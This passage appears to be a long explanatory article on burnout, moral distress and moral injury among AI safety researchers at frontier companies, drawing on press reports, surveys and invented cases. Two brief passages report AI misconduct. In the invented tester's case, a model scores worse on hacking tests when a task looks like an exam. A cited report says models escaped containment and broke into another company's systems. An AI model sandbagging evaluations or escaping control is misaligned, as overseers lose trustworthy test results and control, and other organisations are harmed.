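# Psychological and moral strain on AI safety researchers who partly dispute their employer's aims

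## What the dispute is and what kinds of strain it causes

AI safety researchers work to reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Many work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them think their own employer is developing AI in the wrong way. They may find the company too fast, too secretive or too willing to work for the military, and a few doubt that anyone should be building the technology at all. They stay, at least for a while, because they also believe that the work needs doing and that someone who worries about the danger should do it. The terms used to describe the resulting strain come mostly from research on nurses, soldiers and workplace stress, and some fit these researchers better than others.

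A researcher at a frontier AI company who thinks its product might kill a great many people may agree with its chief executive, whereas an engineer with the same fear in most other industries would be contradicting the firm. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer from September 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both started out with the mission of developing AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and that this attracted many employees who share that mission. That week Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the two companies were racing to build technologies that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within minutes Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, leading research on steering and controlling future systems, publicly confirmed that he also believed AI could kill everyone, and put the risk over the next decade at more than 10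 per cent. As far as an outsider can tell, the two disagreed less about the danger than about what someone worried about it should do.

### What safety researchers do and what they dispute

Much current safety work consists of training models to behave well and monitoring the reasoning they write out while working on a task. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task, "alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work and where they fail. These areas overlap. One well-known alignment method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also made the models more commercially valuable. Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether this was "really"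 safety research, and maintains that it was. A safety researcher who succeeds at her job can therefore help to sell the product whose spread she wants to slow.

Anthropic says openly that safety research should not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. An employee can accept both points and still weigh them differently. This is probably the most common way to share an employer's goal while disputing its means, but the disputes are about quite different things.

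Disputes about pace concern the whole industry. NDTV reported that hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown, but competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. A dispute about a release is narrower, since it concerns whether a particular model should come out on a particular date after the tests it has had. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. An employee could have thought that too early or too late without questioning anything else the company did.

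A researcher who thinks a model is well tested may still object to its military use and refuse to help anyone aim weapons with it. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that, in NDTV's words, permitted "killer drones". Advertising can offend someone who has no view on whether AI could cause extinction, because a company funded by advertising gains by holding its users' attention. Secrecy is awkward to object to because some of it serves safety. Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field, but the same habit of confidentiality can keep a worrying test result from the public.

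Another dispute is over whether to build the technology at all. The companies' own position on this is conditional. Anthropic describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and says that in that case "we must not develop or deploy" it. It adds that the company should act as though this scenario may be true until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. An employee who is more pessimistic about the evidence than her managers disagrees with them about whether advanced AI can be made safe, a question they also treat as decisive.

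It helps to know which of these disputes a researcher is in, because postponing a launch would resolve a disagreement about the launch but not an objection to the whole enterprise.

### Why the companies build what they call dangerous

Companies and their leaders give three main reasons. One is that the benefits justify the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent, but he also promises a world without poverty or disease, which could make the risk look worth taking. The article carried by NDTV objects that such a decision deserves a more democratic process. That objection holds even if Amodei has the odds right, because a handful of companies would be taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

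Another reason is that researchers need access to powerful models to study their dangers. Anthropic argues that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow, that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence. This is a strong argument for giving careful people access to powerful models, but by itself a much weaker one for selling them. Anthropic partly addresses this by adding that an organisation must also learn to build the latest safety research into real systems quickly. OpenAI goes further with "iterative deployment", releasing each model, learning from its problems and fixing them in the next.

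NDTV's article calls the race between companies perhaps the most important reason. Each company expects that someone will build the technology anyway, distrusts its rivals' judgement, and concludes that the responsible party should get there first. Hindustan Times notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic extend this argument to countries, saying they want the United States, and no authoritarian regime, to control the most powerful systems. But every competitor can reason this way, and each then takes the others' speed as evidence that it must hurry. The argument also depends on the company really being more careful than its rivals, which safety researchers are among the few people able to check. A researcher who sees managers cut a round of testing short loses some of her reason for working there.

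### One disputed release

Ruth, an invented researcher, tests models for dangerous abilities before launch. She has three weeks to test a new model. In the second week she notices that it scores worse on tests of hacking skill when the task looks like an exam, so its low scores may be weak evidence that it is safe. She asks for six more weeks. Her managers listen to her, mention a rival's launch, add monitoring and keep the launch date.

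Ruth's feeling that evening is close to what Andrew Jameton, writing about nurses in 1984, called moral distress. It arises when a person has judged which action is right but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to take it (quoted in Morley, Ives and colleagues, 2017, *What is 'moral distress'?*). Jameton distinguished this from a moral dilemma, in which a person cannot tell which option is right. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) explains that he drew the distinction because talk of "dilemmas" softened the nurses' complaint and drew attention away from the institutions and co-workers who had stopped them.

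The distinction matters for AI, where much of the argument concerns things nobody knows yet. If Ruth were simply torn over the release, Jameton's definition would exclude her. Later writers have broadened it. In the 34 papers they analysed, Morley and colleagues found 20 key definitions, some of which include uncertainty, and they concluded that moral distress requires only a moral event, psychological distress and a direct causal link between the two. The narrower sense is more useful here if we change it slightly to mean the distress of believing that one knows the right action while the institution prevents it. Ruth may be wrong about the extra six weeks, but her distress is real either way, and it is not evidence about the model. Jameton later described a version in which people have clear judgements about practices in society but struggle to find a venue for their concerns, which fits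 someone who is not allowed to describe her test results outside the company.

Over the next year Ruth tests five more models, each in less time. She wakes up tired, jokes that her reports are decoration, and begins to suspect that she is no longer any good at her job. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) defines burnout by these three dimensions: overwhelming exhaustion, cynicism and detachment from the job, and a sense of ineffectiveness, all in response to prolonged stress at work. The World Health Organization defines burnout in much the same way and stresses that it is not a medical condition (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019).

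Ruth could burn out from long hours alone, even if she agreed with every launch. Disagreement may add to the strain. Maslach and Leiter write that the risk of burnout rises when a person and a job are poorly matched in workload, control, reward, community, fairness or values. When values clash, people keep having to trade off the work they want to do against the work they have to do. Most of the research behind this list measured stress and burnout at a single point in time and relied on self-reports, so it shows that the two go together but provides much weaker evidence about which causes which.

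Then a criminal group uses one of the models to break into hospital networks, in roughly the way Ruth's tests had hinted at. She had signed the summary that described the risk as acceptable. This could cause moral injury, which *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) describes as the lasting harm that can come from committing, failing to stop or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. In the paper's model, the act must severely and abruptly contradict what a person expects of herself or others, although she may recognise the contradiction only later. The effect on Ruth depends on how she explains what she did. If she thinks "I signed that one summary, under that deadline", she will probably feel guilt, which concerns a particular act and tends to push people to make amends. If she thinks "I am the sort of person who signs",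 she will feel shame, hide from the colleagues who might have corrected her view of herself, and grow more certain over time that nobody could forgive her.

Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who introduced the term in his work with Vietnam veterans, defined moral injury differently, as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Ruth's situation would fit this definition if she learned that a director had promised to take her finding to the board and never did. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* points out that the two definitions are complementary: Litz and colleagues emphasise self-blame, Shay emphasises blaming trusted others, and soldiers often feel both.

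It is uncertain how far any of this applies to office work. Litz and colleagues built their 2009 model around killing and atrocity, and wrote at the time that nobody had yet systematically studied moral injury itself. *A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury* does apply the idea to bad management in ordinary workplaces. The main question is whether moral injury requires a specific event. If the hospital attack never happened and Ruth only lost the same argument six times, it would be hard to call that moral injury under the 2009 model. VanderWeele and colleagues could call it that, because they define moral injury as moral distress that persists. The British Medical Association could too, if sustained moral distress impaired her functioning or did longer-term psychological harm.

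The labels are useful mainly because they point to different remedies. According to *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout*, a review of distress among clinicians (Bornemann-Cimenti, Szilagyi and colleagues, 2026), an exhausted person may need rest and a lighter load, while moral distress may lift once the constraint is removed. Ruth, for example, might have slept well if she had got her six weeks. Moral injury may require someone to acknowledge the wrong, change the conditions that produced it and rebuild trust. The review also warns that these conditions usually overlap and that its contrasts are rough guides, not established tests. *Moral orienting systems* raises a further worry about the growing clinical interest in moral injury, which is that a diagnosis can turn an organisation's failure into one person's illness. A month's leave would do Ruth good, but the test window would still be three weeks.

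### Exit, voice and loyalty

In that second week, Ruth could leave or press for change from within. The economist Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called these responses to a disappointing organisation exit and voice, and used loyalty for the attachment that holds people back from leaving. He at first assumed that people generally gave up nothing by leaving unless they felt loyalty, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. After the American protests over Cambodia and Kent State, he thought this comparison suited only normal times. It also suits a safety researcher badly, because her loyalty may be to the mission more than to the firm. If she believes the mission needs someone in her job, leaving can feel like deserting it, even when she has lost all affection for the company.

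People can also combine the two responses, as Hirschman (2008) made explicit in *Exit and voice*. Ruth can object for a year and then leave, silently or with a public explanation. Leaving would end her complicity, and the signal it sends might change the organisation. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* includes that possibility in its summary of the book. But the NDTV article predicts that, unless something else changes, companies will simply replace the people who quit over safety.

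### Value drift and change of mind

Suppose that Ruth stays, the hospital attack never happens, and two years later she no longer objects to three-week test windows. She may have changed her mind because the extra monitoring caught the misuse she had feared, release after release, and she concluded that it protects people better than longer tests would. Or her values may have drifted, meaning that her commitments changed for reasons other than new evidence or argument. Perhaps objecting was tiring, her friends all worked on launches, and three weeks came to seem normal.

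In both cases, an outside observer sees a former critic who now defends the schedule. Asking Ruth why she changed her mind does not settle which case it is, because someone who has drifted can learn the good arguments afterwards and offer them sincerely. The monitoring logs might help, but they are confidential. Even with the logs, the observer would want to know what Ruth would have concluded if they had shown the opposite, which never happened. The real case is likely to be a mixture in which she did learn something, but from evidence that her employer selected and that reached her among people who hoped she would change her mind. Ruth may not be able to separate these influences herself.

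The same doubt applies to people who move in the other direction. A researcher who grows more hostile to her employer may have seen alarming results, or may have made new friends who admire hostility. An unchanged view doesn't prove much either, since someone can repeat an objection for years after the facts behind it have changed. An Anthropic employee who approved of holding Claude back in 2022 and of releasing it in 2023 could have been applying one rule, that a released model should not be far more capable than what the public already has, or she could have come up with that rule after the decision.

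## Recognising the strain and judging how common it is

People under this kind of strain usually keep working and meeting their deadlines. They tell friends that they are tired, but tiredness is a poor sign of strain in a company where everybody is tired. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, talked to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, such as human extinction. They described clients who at first feel a kind of high from having learned something important and found a way to help, then later settle into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. These clients check the news compulsively and feel that they cannot slow down.

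A frightened researcher may not regard her fear as a symptom. If she believes that AI could kill everyone, fear seems like the accurate response, and calm looks like a failure to take in the facts. Rodriguez admits that she is drawn to this argument. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, answers that constant vigilance prepares the body for short bursts of drastic action and does damage when it goes on for months. That seems right, and it means that a justified fear can still harm the person who has it, for example by upsetting her digestion.

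### What the questionnaires ask

Psychologists measure strain mostly by asking people about it. The best-known questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Its version for jobs without patients or clients has 16 statements on topics such as feeling drained by work, and people rate how often each applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Their ratings are averaged separately for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy. Ruth, the invented tester who lost six arguments over release dates, might average 5 for exhaustion, 4 for cynicism and 2 for efficacy.

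The inventory has no cut-off for deciding whether Ruth is "burned out", so anyone who wants to publish a percentage has to pick one. Suppose 100 testers fill it in. Forty feel exhausted at least once a week, and nine of those forty are also cynical and doubt that they are any good at their jobs. From the same answers, one psychologist could report a burnout rate of 40 per cent and another 9 per cent. Partly for this reason, published rates for nurses and doctors vary widely, and it makes little sense to compare a single figure from a hospital with one from an AI company without checking which cut-off each study used.

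Scales for moral distress work differently. The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals lists 27 situations, and people rate how often each occurs and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding up the products gives a total of at most 432. If Ruth often sees launches go ahead before the tests are finished (3) and finds it quite distressing (3), that situation adds 9. The attack on the hospitals happened once (1) and distressed her as much as anything could (4), so it adds 4. A report template with no space for doubts also adds 4, because she fills it in every day (4) and finds it mildly annoying (1). The method is good at measuring frustrations that pile up but poor at measuring a single terrible event.

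Many of the 27 situations are also about patients, so the form would need adapting for AI researchers. Their version might include shortened test windows or findings dropped from a summary. Somebody would then have to check that high scores correlate with what they should, such as thoughts of leaving over a matter of conscience.

On the Moral Injury Events Scale, people rate how strongly they agree with nine statements about acting against their own moral code, seeing others do wrong and being betrayed by leaders they had trusted. Some of the statements describe what happened and others describe being troubled by it, so the total score does not separate an event from its effect. The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale covers only the aftermath, with 14 statements on shame and lost trust. Even a high score on that scale would not show whether Ruth's work had caused the shame, because people can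 already feel shame for reasons unrelated to their job.

All of these scales overlap with depression. On the PHQ-9, a common screening form, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had nine symptoms, including tiredness, bad sleep, trouble concentrating and feeling like a failure. Each symptom scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is a common reason for a full assessment. Ruth's tiredness would raise her score on both this form and the burnout inventory, and her sense of failure would raise her score on nearly every scale. A depressed colleague who had agreed with every launch could also score high for burnout. Psychologists still argue over whether severe burnout is a separate condition or a depression that people blame on their jobs.

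How much of a person's life the strain affects is a useful but imperfect clue to its cause. If Ruth dreads Monday but still enjoys climbing on Saturday, her job is a plausible cause. If she has stopped enjoying climbing, food and her friends, she should consider depression, whatever she thinks of her employer. No questionnaire can diagnose her, and anyone who is thinking about suicide needs help that day, whatever their score.

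### What staff told the Financial Times

The most detailed account of strain among people in these jobs is a Financial Times investigation published on 22 September 2026. According to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that independently tests the most capable models, were on sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. Sources blamed tight schedules for testing models before release and worry about how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The Ukrainian news site Babel adds that four people described the effect of the testing deadlines. Both outlets were retelling the same investigation, so their agreement does not corroborate it.

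The newspaper also interviewed a Google DeepMind employee who felt that making AI safer was an impossible task. The employee recalled Google staff's protests in April over the use of the company's models for classified American military work, and said that working on AI was risky for mental health in general because nobody knew how others would use the result. The employee said that many people were confused and were resigning or taking leave for their mental health, and that the trouble came partly from feeling a loss of control and partly from feeling that they were making something truly harmful.

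The "many" in that account is one person's estimate. An employee sees her own team, her friends and whoever confides in her, and people who are struggling tend to confide in others who are struggling. The account is good evidence that some DeepMind staff took leave and that at least one colleague linked this to the purpose of the work, but it gives very little indication of whether they were 2 per cent of the staff or 20 per cent.

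The Financial Times counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the previous two years after raising safety concerns. SBS also relays a public statement by Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI in 2026 and returned home to Vietnam. He wrote that building extremely intelligent things takes a toll, and that the decline in mental health is real, miserable, frightening and dangerous. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February, while still at OpenAI, he had written on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing".

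Pham's words should be taken seriously as his own account of a cost he connects with the work, but it would be wrong to add a diagnosis or assume that a dispute with OpenAI made him ill. The February post was about a danger to the world and the later one was about mental health, and any causal link between them is the reader's inference. The two reports describe him only as an OpenAI employee, so he may not have been a safety researcher.

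The same restraint applies to the staff on leave, since someone under stress at work may be ill for other reasons. An outsider who hears of an employee's breakdown or death has no basis for blaming the employer unless a doctor, a coroner or a court has published a finding that the employer was responsible. People in a frightened community are quick to link such events to the employer, and the family may have to live with those claims for a long time.

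### What the Institute's staff can tell us

The Institute is a helpful comparison because its staff need not dispute its aims. Someone who wants independent experts to examine dangerous models before release can work there with a fairly clear conscience. If such people also burn out, disagreeing with one's employer cannot fully explain the strain in this field.

The reports suggest at least two other causes of strain, the deadlines and the findings. The deadlines would exhaust people testing any kind of software. As for the findings, a former researcher at the Institute said that recent progress had particularly alarmed specialists in cyber security and biochemistry, because models could now find flaws in code that people had missed and generate viruses that do not occur in nature. Specialists are best able to see what such results mean. The former researcher described a constant worry about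 whether anything could stop this.

Belief in the mission may itself add to the strain. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, quotes a former Institute employee as saying that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. Even when the two agree on everything, a manager who believes this can always justify asking for another weekend of work, and an employee who believes it has trouble refusing.

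The comparison is flawed because testers at the Institute may suffer from moral distress even when they agree with their own employer. The Institute tests models but does not license them, so a tester who concludes that a company should delay a release may hand over her results and still see the model released on schedule. Sick leave at the Institute therefore cannot show how deadlines and frightening results affect people who are free of such distress.

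A more informative study would compare people at one company who work similar hours and see similar findings, but differ in whether they dispute the company's course. If both groups started with similar exhaustion scores and those who dispute its course scored much higher a year later, disagreement would be a more likely cause. Even then, exhaustion may make people more critical of their employers, so it would matter a good deal which change came first.

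### Thirteen departures

A serious estimate of the rate of senior departures would need the number of senior researchers at each company, counted in the same way as the people who left. If "more than a dozen" means 13 people in two years, 6.5 left each year. That would be 1.3 per cent a year if the three companies together had 500 comparable staff, and 3.25 per cent if they had 200. Both staff numbers are invented to show how much the rate depends on them.

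The 13 were also all senior people who voiced concerns about safety, so the count misses junior staff who left over the same concerns and anyone who gave a different reason, such as wanting to be nearer their parents. It could also include people who were worried about safety but left mainly because another company offered them more interesting work. The count probably understates how many people leave over safety, but outsiders can't say by how much.

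Neither percentage measures strain among those who stayed. Of the 500 hypothetical staff, 487 are still there. Severe strain could affect one in ten of them (about 49 people, nearly four times the number who left) or half of them (more than 240), and the departure rate would still be 1.3 per cent a year. Low turnover could mean that most people are content, that they are unhappy but waiting for their shares to vest, or that they think somebody worse would take over their work.

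### Who talks to reporters

New York Magazine published interviews in October 2026 with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a summary in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, 2026), they left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Not all had been safety researchers. Jacob Coxon had worked on making models more capable, and Pamela Mishkin had led economic research at OpenAI. The interviews are varied enough to be a good source of possible reasons for leaving, but they cannot be used to estimate how common those reasons are, because all eight people had left.

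An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A company has 400 researchers, of whom 80, or 20 per cent, are under severe strain. Over two years, 12 of those 80 leave, as do 16 of the other 320, so strained people make up 12 of the 28 leavers, or 43 per cent. A magazine then asks the leavers for interviews, and eight agree. Six of the eight had been under severe strain, because strained people have more to say and the article is about people like them. Readers therefore see a group in which 75 per cent were under severe strain, although the rate in the company was 20 per cent and everyone interviewed gave an accurate account.

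The selection can also make severe strain look rarer than it is. Illness, shame or a non-disparagement agreement might keep the most distressed leavers quiet, and then perhaps only one of the eight would have been under severe strain. So we cannot correct for the selection just by lowering the number. Hindsight also affects interviews with leavers, because a person who has made a large and public decision will naturally remember the months before it as leading to it. She may be right, but she would have described some of those months differently at the time.

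Reporters have also reached employees who stayed, and their accounts show at least that worry is not confined to people who are leaving. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on a dozen employees across the companies, who described colleagues gathering in encrypted chats and at private dinners after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's warnings, "It's what we've all been saying". Nine of the dozen said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been meeting since the summer, after OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

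But "all" here meant the members of a group chat, and people who find such warnings tiresome presumably leave the chat or never join it. Six of the dozen said that some AI workers were urging executives to pause development. That doesn't mean six workers were urging it, since all six could have had the same few colleagues in mind. Besides, the article is about alarm and organising rather than strain, and a person can be alarmed and busy organising yet in better spirits than she has been for months. Rodriguez reports that some people who work on these risks found that starting concrete work reduced their anxiety.

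A burst of articles in one month is poor evidence that strain rose in that month, though the fear they report may still be real. Coxon resigned on 9 September, the Financial Times article appeared on 22 September and the New York Magazine interviews followed on 5 October. Coxon features in nearly all of the coverage, so four articles do not describe four separate groups of people. In those weeks employees were also more willing than usual to talk about fear, and editors were more willing to print it.

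### Surveys and neighbouring professions

Nobody seems to have published a survey of staff at frontier AI companies that measures burnout, moral distress or moral injury. The closest is a 2026 survey by Greenberg's team of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and other causes they consider neglected and very important. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

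Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the typical respondent ticked six psychological challenges from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68 per cent, followed by imposter syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job) at 60 per cent, burnout at 59, guilt at 56 and anxiety at 54. Fifty-two per cent said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

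Rodriguez found it odd that so many people had thought about leaving and so few had a disorder. Greenberg explained that people can struggle a good deal without reaching the threshold for a disorder, which fits the therapists' description of people who carry on working. People with severe depression may also have already left these jobs, or may not have felt like filling in a survey.

The 59 per cent figure for burnout needs some caution. Respondents reported having some experience of burnout, and Greenberg points out that the word means different things to different people, so the figure is not comparable to an average score on the Maslach inventory. The sample was also small. If 80 randomly chosen people had answered, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. But respondents were not randomly chosen, and some dropped out before finishing. If, for example, 110 people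 began and only 60 answered the burnout question, 35 of them with yes, the share among all who began could be anywhere from 32 per cent, if none of the other 50 had ever burned out, to 77 per cent, if all of them had. That range also leaves out people who saw the invitation and ignored it.

The survey also did not cover whether people disputed their employer's aims, which is the question that matters most here. Somebody at an animal charity probably agrees with its aims completely. The 59 per cent figure therefore roughly indicates how people feel in demanding jobs with a moral purpose. The additional effect of working for a company one objects to is unknown.

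Comparing AI safety researchers with postdocs helps test whether thinking about extinction is what wears the researchers down. When the journal Nature surveyed about 7,600 postdocs around the world, 51 per cent said that they had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. That is slightly more than the 45 per cent in Greenberg's survey, even though most postdocs do not work on preventing extinction. Long hours, competition for status and weak boundaries between work and the rest of life may explain much of the strain in both groups. This explanation is less flattering than one based on the importance of the work, which is a reason to take it seriously. The comparison is loose, though, because the surveys asked different questions and because insecure contracts are a bigger problem for postdocs than for well-paid employees of Anthropic. Such insecurity may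 well trouble the many people in AI safety who depend on a series of short fellowships.

Other professions each resemble safety research in one respect. Nurses, like Ruth, often know what they would do if the decision were theirs. But a nurse usually sees what happens to the patient within hours, whereas Ruth argues about a probability and may never learn whether she was right. Content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from websites, regularly see distressing content. Their risk is closer to trauma because they see records of things that have happened to people, while a biologist who tests a model is disturbed by what she infers somebody could do with its answer. Rates of distress among moderators would be a poor guide to hers, although they might be a fair guide for a colleague whose job is to get a model to produce descriptions of abuse.

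Responsible-AI practitioners probably have the daily work most similar to that of AI safety researchers. They try to make a technology company's products fairer or less harmful, usually with little authority over their release. Like safety researchers, they depend on persuading product teams that have their own deadlines, but they are less likely to believe that the product could kill everyone. Most evidence about these practitioners comes from interviews, which are useful for describing the strain but not for estimating how many people have it.

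Strain also seems to have risen across the technology industry, for reasons that have little to do with safety. A 2026 Lenny's Newsletter survey of tech workers found that burnout had risen 11 points in a year and that four in ten respondents worried about losing their jobs. An AI company that found a similar rise among its safety staff should check whether burnout had also risen among its sales staff before blaming its release policy.

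*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is a forum post by someone who spent a summer at Constellation, an office shared by people from many AI safety organisations. It mentions "a fair amount of burnout" and similar worries from others there. Such impressions are useful because there is so little other evidence, and they agree with the survey. But the post and the survey both come from the same small community, and some people may have contributed to both.

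A company could learn much more about its own staff fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same burnout and depression questionnaires twice a year, asking separately whether they dispute the company's course, and continuing to ask for a while after they leave. Anonymity would be difficult to protect. In a team of six, a manager may easily guess which person is exhausted, ashamed and opposed to the next launch, and that person knows this when filling in the form. An outside body would have to hold the answers and publish results only for larger groups. If the most worried people still didn't trust it, the figures would be too low and could falsely reassure the company.

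## Deciding whether to join, in what role and on what terms

A person with an offer from a frontier AI company can't look up how many of its safety staff are exhausted, or how many took the job with the same misgivings she has. The arguments about joining are better developed than the data, but their strength varies greatly with the job and the contract.

### The case for joining

The case for joining rests mostly on access, since outsiders get the newest models, large amounts of computing power and the software for big experiments late or not at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If the most dangerous systems spend months inside a company before anyone else sees them, some of the people worried about them should work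 there.

Access can also help a finding affect the company's decisions sooner. An outside researcher has to publish and hope that the right person at the company reads her paper and changes his plans. A researcher inside has a manager who is supposed to make the case for her findings. This often fails, as it did for Ruth, but speed matters if very powerful systems arrive within a few years, because a finding that takes two years to reach the people training them may be useless.

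Employees can also have a lot of power as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He also argues that staff objections have achieved a good deal with modest effort. This seems plausible, but collective power helps a worried researcher only if enough of her colleagues want what she wants, and in 2023 the staff used theirs to bring the chief executive back.

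If she refuses the job, it may go to someone who cares less about the danger, while she competes for scarce outside funding that somebody else would have used just as well. I expect this to hold for many engineering jobs, but the argument is weaker for safety teams, because far more people want those jobs than can get them and the runner-up may be nearly as worried as she is.

Finally, the jobs offer money, status and training. These can help AI safety as well as the researcher, since savings pay for riskier work later and legislators listen to former insiders. 80,000 Hours credits Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, with mentoring about 50 people in four years, of whom seven now do important work at frontier AI companies and several hold important government or regulatory roles, though he might have mentored as many from a university. Money and status also give a candidate a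 strong motive to find all the other arguments for joining convincing. She can check for this by asking whether she would take the same job at the salary an outside organisation would pay.

### The case against

A frontier AI company mainly produces more capable models, and opponents of joining think that most safety work there helps it keep doing so. Some safety methods improve the product, as training on people's judgements did. Tests for dangerous abilities can become targets for engineers who want to raise a model's scores. Even research with no commercial use can reassure customers and regulators. On this view, a researcher doesn't change much by refusing to work on capabilities, because her other work still makes it easier for the company to continue.

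The decision depends mainly on what the company would do without the safety work. Solving a safety problem speeds up a launch if the company would otherwise have delayed it, and makes the launch safer if the company would have gone ahead anyway. Both surely happen, in proportions that vary by company and team. A candidate can get some evidence by asking the team she would join when one of its findings last delayed a launch, and for how long.

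Opponents also doubt that anyone can steer these companies from inside. Many safety-minded employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. A new employee would have to gain influence, keep her own views while doing so, push against the company's commercial interests and survive the reaction. If she had an even chance at each step, she would succeed one time in 16. Some newer evidence points the other way. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion that is reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic, though someone in her first year is unlikely to be one of the elite.

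Some people plan to join so that they can raise the alarm if needed. They can probably do this only once, may be too junior to see the decisive information, and have to choose a moment when outsiders will understand what alarms them. The plan is also fragile because the employer may dismiss them, for whatever reason, before that moment comes. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a newsletter post from the autumn of 2026, mentions that OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that the companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

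AI companies hire safety researchers so selectively that anyone they want can usually do good research elsewhere, for example at an independent evaluator, a government institute or a policy organisation. Outsiders can also say in public that a release was a mistake. For people who are already skilled, these are fairly good reasons not to join just for the experience. They are weaker reasons not to join for access to the companies' models, because even a skilled researcher can't test a model she can't use.

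Another objection to joining doesn't depend on consequences. A researcher may think it wrong to help an organisation impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it, even if her own work reduces that risk. No estimate of her impact can answer this objection. She should work out whether she believes it before she accepts the job, because if she half believes it and joins on the basis of such an estimate, she risks moral distress, and possibly moral injury if something goes badly wrong.

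### Why some of them stay

For its 2026 video series "From Inside", Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, asked people in these jobs why they still go to work if they think their industry may wipe out humanity. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article about the series, Nanda puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls a ridiculously high number. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he leaves.

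The second half of his answer is almost certainly true, but it would be equally true of someone whose work did no good. His answer therefore depends on the first half, which rests on a belief about his own usefulness that he has strong reasons to want to keep. He may well be right. Unlike most employees' work, his is mostly public, so other researchers can judge it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described the general problem bluntly, saying that people should distrust what she says because the company pays her.

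Others in the series draw the opposite conclusion from similar fears. SMARTmania's Czech-language *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they trap one another and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, an employee who says "they won't stop because I leave" is describing a choice the companies keep making, and she might reasonably try to change it.

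At the time of the Czech report, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them. It found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and people who stay in their jobs for financial reasons, such as a mortgage, are unlikely to volunteer for a video about extinction. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon's warnings.

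### A calculation with two offers

Anders, a hypothetical engineer, has offers from a frontier company's safety team and an independent evaluator. His unit of value is the good he would do in one year at the evaluator beyond what the runner-up for that job would have done, so four years there are worth 4 units.

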